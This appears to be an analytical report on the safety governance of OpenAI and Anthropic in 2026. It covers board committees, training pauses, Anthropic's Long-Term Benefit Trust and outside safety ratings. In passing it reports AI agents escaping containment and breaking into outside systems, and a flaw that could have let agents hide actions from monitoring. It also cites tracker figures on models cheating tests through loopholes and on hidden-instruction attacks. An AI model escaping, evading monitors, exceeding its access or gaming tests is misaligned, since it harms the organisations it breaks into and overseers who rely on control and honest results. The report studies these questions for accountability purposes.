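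In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Violating it can lead to penalties under SB 53. The older framework also covers models OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases. The Hugging Face attack came from a model OpenAI never intended to release, so the framework with legal force may have barely covered it.

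An earlier release raises similar doubts. According to the House members' letter, in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it considered high-risk for cybersecurity without some of the safeguards its framework prescribed. OpenAI justified this by saying that the model couldn't act autonomously for long periods, although the company had acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for that ability. This looks like a decision the safety committee should have questioned. The committee may have done so, since Kolter spoke of many questions before releases, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

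Most of the critics' evidence shows that outsiders can't see much oversight, but it doesn't show that there is none. The staffing criticism is stronger, because hiring is hard to hide and the nonprofit announced its other hires.

### Who decided the pauses?

OpenAI slowed down several times after the Hugging Face incident, and its defenders can cite this as evidence that its safeguards work. In early August it paused some training and testing because Astra was approaching the critical level. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again after the September escape, and a week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

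| When | What stopped | Who decided, as far as is public | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2026 | Two models | The committee formally requested a delay each time | Not public |
| August 2026 | Some training and testing | OpenAI has not said | The largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September 2026 | Training of the most capable models | OpenAI announced it as a company decision | Training resumed on 1 October |
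| 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The head of safety systems explained the decision | Not public |

The evidence that management made the decision is clearest for GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News that OpenAI had to balance laziness, where a model gives up too easily, against excessive persistence, where it may do things that nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but not good enough at staying within its instructions. This sounds like an ordinary engineering judgement about a product, and no directors appear in the account.

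Nobody mentioned the committee being involved in the other two pauses, but that is only weak evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI would have had a good reason to advertise a decision by the committee, with two attorneys general watching, but the committee's two earlier requests remained secret until Kolter had to testify. Managers may also have paused because they expected the committee to insist if they didn't, in which case the committee would deserve some of the credit without having made any decision.

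OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it restarted in October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company first had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting.

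OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The committee would be an obvious body to decide whether the conditions for a restart had been met, and OpenAI could say whether the committee made that decision without revealing anything sensitive.

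### The Preparedness team

A part-time committee depends heavily on the people who assess risks inside the company. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did much of that work, judging whether models could cause catastrophes and designing ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

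The two sides largely agree about what the new arrangement is but disagree about what to call it. Senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

Critics see a loss of independence because the people who judge a risk may now work in the same team as those who want to finish the model. Previously, one team was responsible for the overall assessment, and outsiders could hold it to account afterwards. OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. *OpenAI Report Card* places the latest break-up before the Hugging Face incident, which makes the critics' case look stronger than it is. If the Financial Times is right about the date, that team still existed when the warnings were missed.

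The favourable reading of the reorganisation is that a central safety team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work beside the engineers see problems earlier and can get them fixed. TNW notes that many security organisations have reorganised similarly, and that OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August after the change.

The bank studies discussed earlier partly support the critics, because they favour a single senior risk officer with real standing. Jain could fill that role if the job includes reporting directly to the committee, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it does. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in the autumn, thinks the problem extends beyond the reporting structure. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems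 only after they appear, and that it has much less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation.

### A new director who thinks the risk is high

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he can attend the commercial board's meetings but can't vote. His appointment gave the nonprofit the required second director who serves only on its board, about six weeks before the deadline.

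*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move. The timing fits that suspicion, but Christiano is an odd choice for a company that only wants good publicity. On the day he joined, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these figures were subjective. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the other committee members were taking the issues seriously.

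He brings technical knowledge that lets the committee ask better questions, which fits the evidence from banks that expertise on a risk committee matters. However, his time is limited because he still works as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To avoid a conflict of interest, he has to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models there, so the government loses one of its best-known specialists for that work.

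### California sues the nonprofit and the company

Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta in May to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and sued on 16 November 2026.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

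To show how serious the danger is, the complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in Christiano's statement about joining the board, so California is apparently quoting a committee member in its complaint against the nonprofit he now helps to govern.

The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which the state could have used without the 2025 agreement. The agreement also doesn't seem to have given Bonta the information he wanted. It provides for regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but he still had to issue subpoenas, and he says the company answered them with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The dispute also makes the committee's record more important, because the case could show when the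 directors learned about the warning signs if it reaches pretrial discovery.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Other developers' models have also broken into outside systems, but *Not For Private Gain* considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would place assessors inside the company, a reform that critics consider too limited.

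### The mission report and the stock market listing

OpenAI also has to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it isn't clear whether it has since. *Not For Private Gain* calls for the report to say when the committee has used its powers, how it heard about safety incidents, how many people support its work, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreement apparently doesn't require these details, so OpenAI could comply and still reveal little about the committee.

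The next change to the structure may come when OpenAI sells shares to the public. In June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had filed preliminary papers with the US securities regulator but had not decided when to list. By October it planned to list in 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*. The nonprofit's special shares should let it keep appointing the company's directors after the listing. *Not For Private Gain* has asked OpenAI to confirm that this power and the committee's contractual rights will both survive.

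A listing would also make an existing conflict of interest more visible. The nonprofit has become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reposts a New York Times article. If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, a delay that lowers the share price by 1% costs the nonprofit about $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. Its directors could sincerely believe that protecting the share price serves the mission, because the money pays for medical research and other good causes. But the company's directors are supposed to ignore stockholders' interests in safety decisions, and the nonprofit is one of the largest stockholders.

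## How far can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust constrain the company?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove at least three of the company's seven directors, and by most accounts four. It can't halt a model directly, so it has to work through those directors. Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its seven founders have also held a special share that gives them a majority of ordinary stockholder votes. This structure is much better at protecting the company from investors who want faster profits than at protecting the public from a mistake by the founders.

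### How the Trust works

Anthropic justified the Trust in 2023 by pointing to externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who have no part in it. A dangerous model could harm members of the public, who can't bargain with an AI company the way its customers and suppliers can. Since directors normally answer only to stockholders, Anthropic wanted people with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its board.

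The mechanism has four steps:

1. Anthropic created a new class of stock, Class T, for the Trust. In the listed company this is a single share with no claim on profits, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.
2. The share entitles the Trust to elect and remove a set number of directors.
3. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic decide how to use that right. The Trust is supposed to have five of them, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.
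4. The directors they choose vote on the company's major decisions, including who runs it.

Anthropic expected the trustees to prepare for extreme events, not to intervene in everyday business. They would, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which means it exists to achieve an aim, in this case the company's mission. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The lawyers who helped design it wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mentioned no such right for the public. If the trustees did nothing about a dangerous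 model, the people best placed to sue them might be those who wanted to release it. OpenAI, by contrast, made its safety commitments to two state attorneys general.

The trustees' one-year terms are less of a problem than they would be in a regulator's statute, because the other trustees decide who stays. The company still has some influence over membership. It chose the first five trustees, and the trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about new ones.

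The trustees can ask for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable. It must also give the trustees advance notice of certain actions that would significantly change the company. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can also stop company decisions. The 2023 accounts describe only a right to notice, so the trustees would normally have to stop a decision by persuading or replacing directors.

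### How long the Trust took to get a majority

In 2023 the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, or sooner if the company raised enough money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, describes the company's founding document, which he obtained from the state of Delaware. Under that document, the Trust would gain the power to elect a majority on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

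A reader commenting on that post cited a total of $13.7 billion raised by November 2024. If the board had made its determination by then, the Trust was entitled to a majority by July 2025, nine months before it had one. It isn't clear when the board made the determination or which money it counted. Either way, the rule had a weakness, because it let the board decide part of the timing before the Trust had a majority on it.

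| Date | What happened | Directors elected by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Trust appoints Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent | 1 |
| May 2025 | It appoints Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins the board | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis | 4 of 7 |
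| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 of 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | His seat is still empty | 3 of 6 |

Outsiders had trouble working out even these numbers. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. But Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, pointed out in an online discussion that Anthropic's announcement about Liddell two months earlier had not mentioned the Trust. Kingston came to think Anthropic was probably counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a Trust appointee. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), later listed Liddell in one of the Trust's four seats and Amodei as elected by common stockholders. The table follows that list.

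By this count, directors elected by the Trust had held a majority of the board for only 38 days by early October 2026, from Narasimhan's appointment to Kreps's departure. The Trust had the right to fill four seats but left one empty for more than four months.

### The votes after the listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The prospectus describes five classes of stock. Investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, and that share always carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters.

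UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes that the 50.1% doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own, and that new shares won't dilute it. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and the majority decides, so four founders can determine the result. Class A stockholders together have the remaining 49.9%.

Those votes elect three of the seven directors. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September, and The Straits Times published its report as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Two of those seats go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

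Reuters wrote that the Trust elects the other four, which would give it a clear majority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, calls one of the four seats "trickier". Other reports say that the Trust nominates this director but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. If they are right, the Trust fills only three seats alone, and a serious disagreement between the Trust and the founders could go three ways:

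- If the founders accept the Trust's first choice, its directors can outvote the others by four to three.
- If the two sides settle on a compromise candidate, the board may split three to three, and that person decides.
- If they can't agree, the seat may stay empty. Under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive breaks ties, so the founders would win a three-to-three vote if the listed company has kept that rule.

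The founders would therefore prefer an empty seat to a director who might vote against them, and they could keep it empty by withholding consent. The Trust's three directors could still win by persuading one of the three directors elected by stockholders, but two of those three are the chief executive and his sister.

| Action | Can the Trust do it alone? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elect or remove three directors | Yes | Nothing |
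| Fill the seventh seat | Reports differ | Possibly the consent of a committee that the founders control |
| Ask for documents and staff time | Yes, with exceptions | Anthropic can withhold some information |
| Dismiss the chief executive | No | A majority of the board |
| Halt a model or a training run | No | A board majority or the managers' agreement |
| Stop stockholders from changing the Trust | Not if enough of them agree | Enough votes against the change |

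According to the prospectus, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust can elect most of the board. This exempts Anthropic from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its power to elect directors has helped a founder keep a formal role in choosing them. The audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

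The founders' share begins to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain in Founder LLC. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that an investor who wins one election can't replace all the directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. But he thinks that point will come well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world, when the most dangerous decisions may already have been made.

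### Could the Trust dismiss the chief executive?

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. A spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not dismiss executives even after appointing a majority of the directors.

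The directors could still dismiss the chief executive, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis was possible. A sudden dismissal is less likely, though, because trustees who lost confidence in the chief executive would have to convince at least four directors or replace those who disagreed. The directors also have duties to stockholders and don't have to follow the trustees' instructions.

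OpenAI's directors had the legal power they needed but failed because they lost the support of their staff, and the extra step does not solve that problem. Anthropic's employees also own valuable stock and could probably find work at a competitor within days. If they backed the founders, a board majority might be as powerless as OpenAI's was.

### Who can overrule the Trust

The best-known sceptical argument, made by Stein-Perlman in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), is that the Trust's power lasts only as long as stockholders tolerate it. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust without its consent, and Anthropic had not published the details, so it had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stein-Perlman did not claim to have proved the Trust powerless, and thought a single unpublished document might settle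 the matter.

Anthropic had already explained that the Trust was an experiment and that an irreversible mistake in its design could damage the company. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could therefore change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, and the required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. Some such provision seems reasonable for a new kind of body, but stockholders may most want to use it when the Trust is doing its job.

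The 2024 certificate addressed part of the criticism. Changing its provisions on the Trust required the support of at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of seven, six directors would have to agree, so any two could block the change. The version in force in October 2026 also let the Trust refuse to convert its special share into an ordinary one. According to loops, no clause in that version allowed stockholders to override the Trust, so any such clause must be in the separate trust agreement, which is not public.

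The company rewrote its certificate for the listing. According to press reports before the filing, changing the Trust without its consent required 85% of the voting power. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards that and only Class A stockholders held the rest, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the other votes, so investors with just over 30% of those votes could block a change.

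Anthropic's employees receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain special matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Unlike the OpenAI staff who forced Altman's return, Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote in a dispute over the Trust's existence.

This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, so those who plan to keep the most money have the least influence. Many employees also joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might side with the trustees. Still, employees who have pledged stock want it to be worth a lot, and they are more likely to trust founders they work with than trustees they have hardly met.

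The prospectus resolved several earlier doubts. In 2024, TIME asked whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, then its largest backers. Both now hold Class N shares, which have almost no votes. Anthropic also can't weaken the Trust's right to elect directors by issuing more stock. If the Trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. The remaining danger comes mainly from the founders and their staff.

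Sceptics also worried that the company could go to court to control the trustees. Someone Stein-Perlman consulted said that the right to enforce a trust agreement is normal in Delaware and matters only if trustees break the rules. Stein-Perlman had not verified this claim, which would be easier to judge if Anthropic published the agreement.

### Who the trustees are and what they do

Another criticism, from Mowshowitz, is that the trustees make the Trust look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees might stop a fraud or an executive's attempt to seize control, but miss a technical reason to delay a model.

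The first trustees included two people with a strong background in AI safety. Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center. The other three worked mainly in global health, development and charity. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and by mid-2024 the Trust had not replaced either of them.

In mid-2026 Kingston counted three trustees, although the Trust is supposed to have five. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the Trust, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. If trustees decide by majority, two of them could choose most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Kingston thought the group covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but covered the risk of losing control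 of AI less well.

The trustees and the directors in the Trust's seats do have relevant experience. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, as Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment, so he knows how a risk that specialists underestimated can spread. He has also endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Narasimhan runs a company that must test its products for years before selling them. He and Liddell, who both hold Trust seats, are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee. But none of the directors in the Trust's seats is an AI safety researcher. When the Trust appointed Hastings, Shah praised his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

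The bank studies described earlier suggest that this gap matters. The Trust could easily fill it by making an alignment researcher a trustee, appointing one to an empty board seat, or using its right to company resources to hire technical advisers.

Very little is public about what the trustees do. Anthropic reportedly sends them its assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release. If the assessments arrive early enough, the trustees get more systematic information than Boeing's directors had about aircraft safety. But the Trust doesn't have to make any public filings, and Anthropic has not published a record of the trustees' advice. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the trustees meet, how much time they have to read the assessments or what they have objected to.

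Of Anthropic's decisions, the trustees seem most likely to have influenced the one to release Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected users. They reportedly played a part in it, and Anthropic's prospectus cites it as evidence that the company restricts products for safety reasons. But the founders had strong reasons of their own to be careful with this model, so the trustees may have changed the decision, improved its details or simply agreed.

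When Zachary Robinson, one of the first trustees, left the Trust, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that the company's leaders had stayed committed to safety and public benefit as it grew. He had seen more of the Trust's work than its critics have, but few people criticise an organisation in a farewell statement that it publishes.

### Two tests in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The company dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough, and might now continue if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

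The Trust could not have blocked the change through the board. The directors approve changes to the policy, and Anthropic only consults the trustees about them. Hastings, Kreps and Liddell were the only directors in Trust seats that month. If all three had voted against the change, they could at best have tied the vote, and the chief executive could have broken the tie if the certificate already gave him that power.

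No public evidence shows that the trustees objected. They may have thought that pausing alone would only help less careful companies, and their duty is to the company's mission, not to any particular version of its scaling policy. Or they may have had doubts but decided the issue wasn't worth a confrontation. Either way, managers and directors could remove the company's strongest public safety promise without the Trust's consent. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

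The second test came that summer, when Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It then stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The company announced these pauses as its own decisions, and there is no public account of the trustees or the board's safety committee asking for them. Anthropic created the Trust for this kind of emergency, so a short statement of what the trustees knew and when would be useful evidence of how well the Trust works.

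The managers chose to pause, so nobody knows what would have happened if they had refused. The three directors in Trust seats could not have outvoted the other three, because Kreps's seat was empty. At that time the trustees could have filled the seat without asking the founders.

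## Do developers with stronger formal governance have better safety records?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with special oversight bodies, get the highest safety grades from the best-known outside rating. But part of each grade is for governance itself. In summer 2026, both companies also reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Developers are too few, and differ in too many ways, for a comparison to show whether the oversight bodies improved safety.

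### What each developer has on paper

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a summary of each developer's structure and safety rules. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Developer | Special oversight body | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the safety policy |
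| OpenAI | Nonprofit parent with a Safety and Security Committee | The company's leaders, though the committee can reverse them |
| Google DeepMind, part of Google | None | An unspecified "governance function" |
| Meta | None | The Chief AI Officer |
| xAI, maker of the Grok models | None | Its rules don't say |
| Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, both Chinese | None | No published safety framework |

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees direct power in one narrow case. The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk its competitors already create. In other cases, the institute found it unclear whether either body could veto a release.

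xAI used to have slightly more structure. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024, but it was still claiming the status in court a year later. SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

The two Chinese companies may have more oversight than the table shows, because in China more of it comes from the state. National rules require security assessments before a service launches, and violators can be fined up to 5% of turnover. But none of the binding national rules explicitly addresses the most extreme risks.

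### How the ratings work

The summer 2026 index, the fourth edition, covers nine developers and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each developer a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

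Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify most of what companies report about themselves. Some of the indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than safety, such as answering the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did, or endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that developers publish, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them for SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier round of the ratings, a score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention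 a principle.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was widest for risk governance, at 75% versus 20%. Only Anthropic documented anything like a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. SaferAI has updated its online ranking since then, most recently in July 2026.

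*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines whether AI companies kept the pledges they made to the US government in 2023. The researchers turned the wording of each pledge into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company advances AI safety research. A company gets a point only if public documents show that it did what it promised. The rule is clear and others can check it, but it favors companies that publish a lot and gives no credit for promises kept without public evidence.

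The pledge most relevant to containing risk is the promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Two of the four have special oversight bodies, which may have softened the changes in private but didn't prevent them.

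### Removing the points for governance

A rating that awards points for governance can't be used to test whether governance works, because a developer with an impressive board would score higher even if the board did nothing. In the 2026 index, governance is one of the six domains, and the safety frameworks domain has another indicator for risk governance. If the indicators in that domain count equally, governance makes up about 21% of the overall score (1/6 + 1/24). In SaferAI's study, governance seems to make up a quarter of the score, since the best scores in the four dimensions (75%, 54%, 47% and 28%) average exactly 51%.

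The index's published figures imply that Anthropic would average 2.53 to 2.59 without the governance domain, compared with 2.66 overall, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, which therefore add up to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. The institute appears to round letter grades down, since OpenAI's 2.28 became a C although a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic's B for governance therefore means a score between 3.0 and 3.3. Subtracting that score from 15.96 and dividing by five gives the range above.

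| Developer | Overall score | Score without governance | Governance grade | Current harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.53–2.59 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.28–2.34 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01–2.07 | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92–1.06 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.84–0.90 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 | F | F |
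| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | 0.42–0.56 | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 | F | F |

Removing the governance domain doesn't change the companies' order. If the safety frameworks domain is removed as well, the top three stay the same, but the published grades are no longer enough to tell whether Meta or Z.ai comes fourth. So the points for governance don't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI lead.

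Most of the remaining domains measure tests, plans and disclosures. The current harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes. It covers how models perform on outside safety tests, how well companies protect users' privacy, and how they respond to serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no special oversight body, do better in this domain than Meta and almost as well as Google DeepMind. eWeek similarly warned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

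The governance grade also covers more than oversight bodies, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing. These indicators do allow a direct comparison of written rules with practice. The institute scored each whistleblowing policy out of 10, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. A developer evidently doesn't need a special oversight body to write a decent policy. Nor does a decent policy guarantee that people can speak freely, since reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. Meta was the worst case, because it had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

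### What six companies can show

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks, the correlation for n companies is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For six companies this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. Of the 720 possible rankings of six companies, 12 match a given ranking closely enough to reach a correlation of at least 0.886, and another 12 match its reverse equally closely. Chance alone therefore produces a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, in 24 of 720 cases, or 3.3% of the time. A correlation of at least 0.83, the next possible value down, occurs in either direction in 42 of 720 cases, or 5.8%, which fails the usual 5% test.

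To pass this test, the two rankings can differ by at most two separate swaps between neighbours. Even if governance and safety were moderately related, the rankings would usually fail, so a failure would be only weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud, the governance and current harms grades have a correlation of 0.93, which is above the significance threshold. Replacing Alibaba Cloud with Z.ai lowers the correlation to 0.88, just under the threshold. Tied grades make the threshold approximate. For all nine developers, the correlation is 0.83 and the threshold is lower, at about 0.70, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

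This strong correlation is less impressive because the two grades aren't independent. The same small panel assigned both, using the same institute's evidence. Reviewers who think well of a company's governance may also be more forgiving about its incidents. SaferAI's ratings don't provide an independent check, because the institute uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI to grade safety frameworks.

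### A measure with no points for governance

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a tracker in late 2026 that measures how models behave as agents. One test counts how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

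This seems to support the idea that special oversight bodies help, but Google's Gemini 4 models did best on another test, which measures how often attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in what it reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models came close behind. Google oversees all its models through the same structure, so that structure can't explain why one does so badly on the first test and others do so well on the second. The difference probably has more to do with what each engineering team worked on.

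Ranking the four developers by cheating rate and by governance grade gives a correlation of 0.6. With only four companies, even perfect agreement would prove little, because two random rankings would match exactly or be exact opposites 8.3% of the time (2 of 24 possible orderings).

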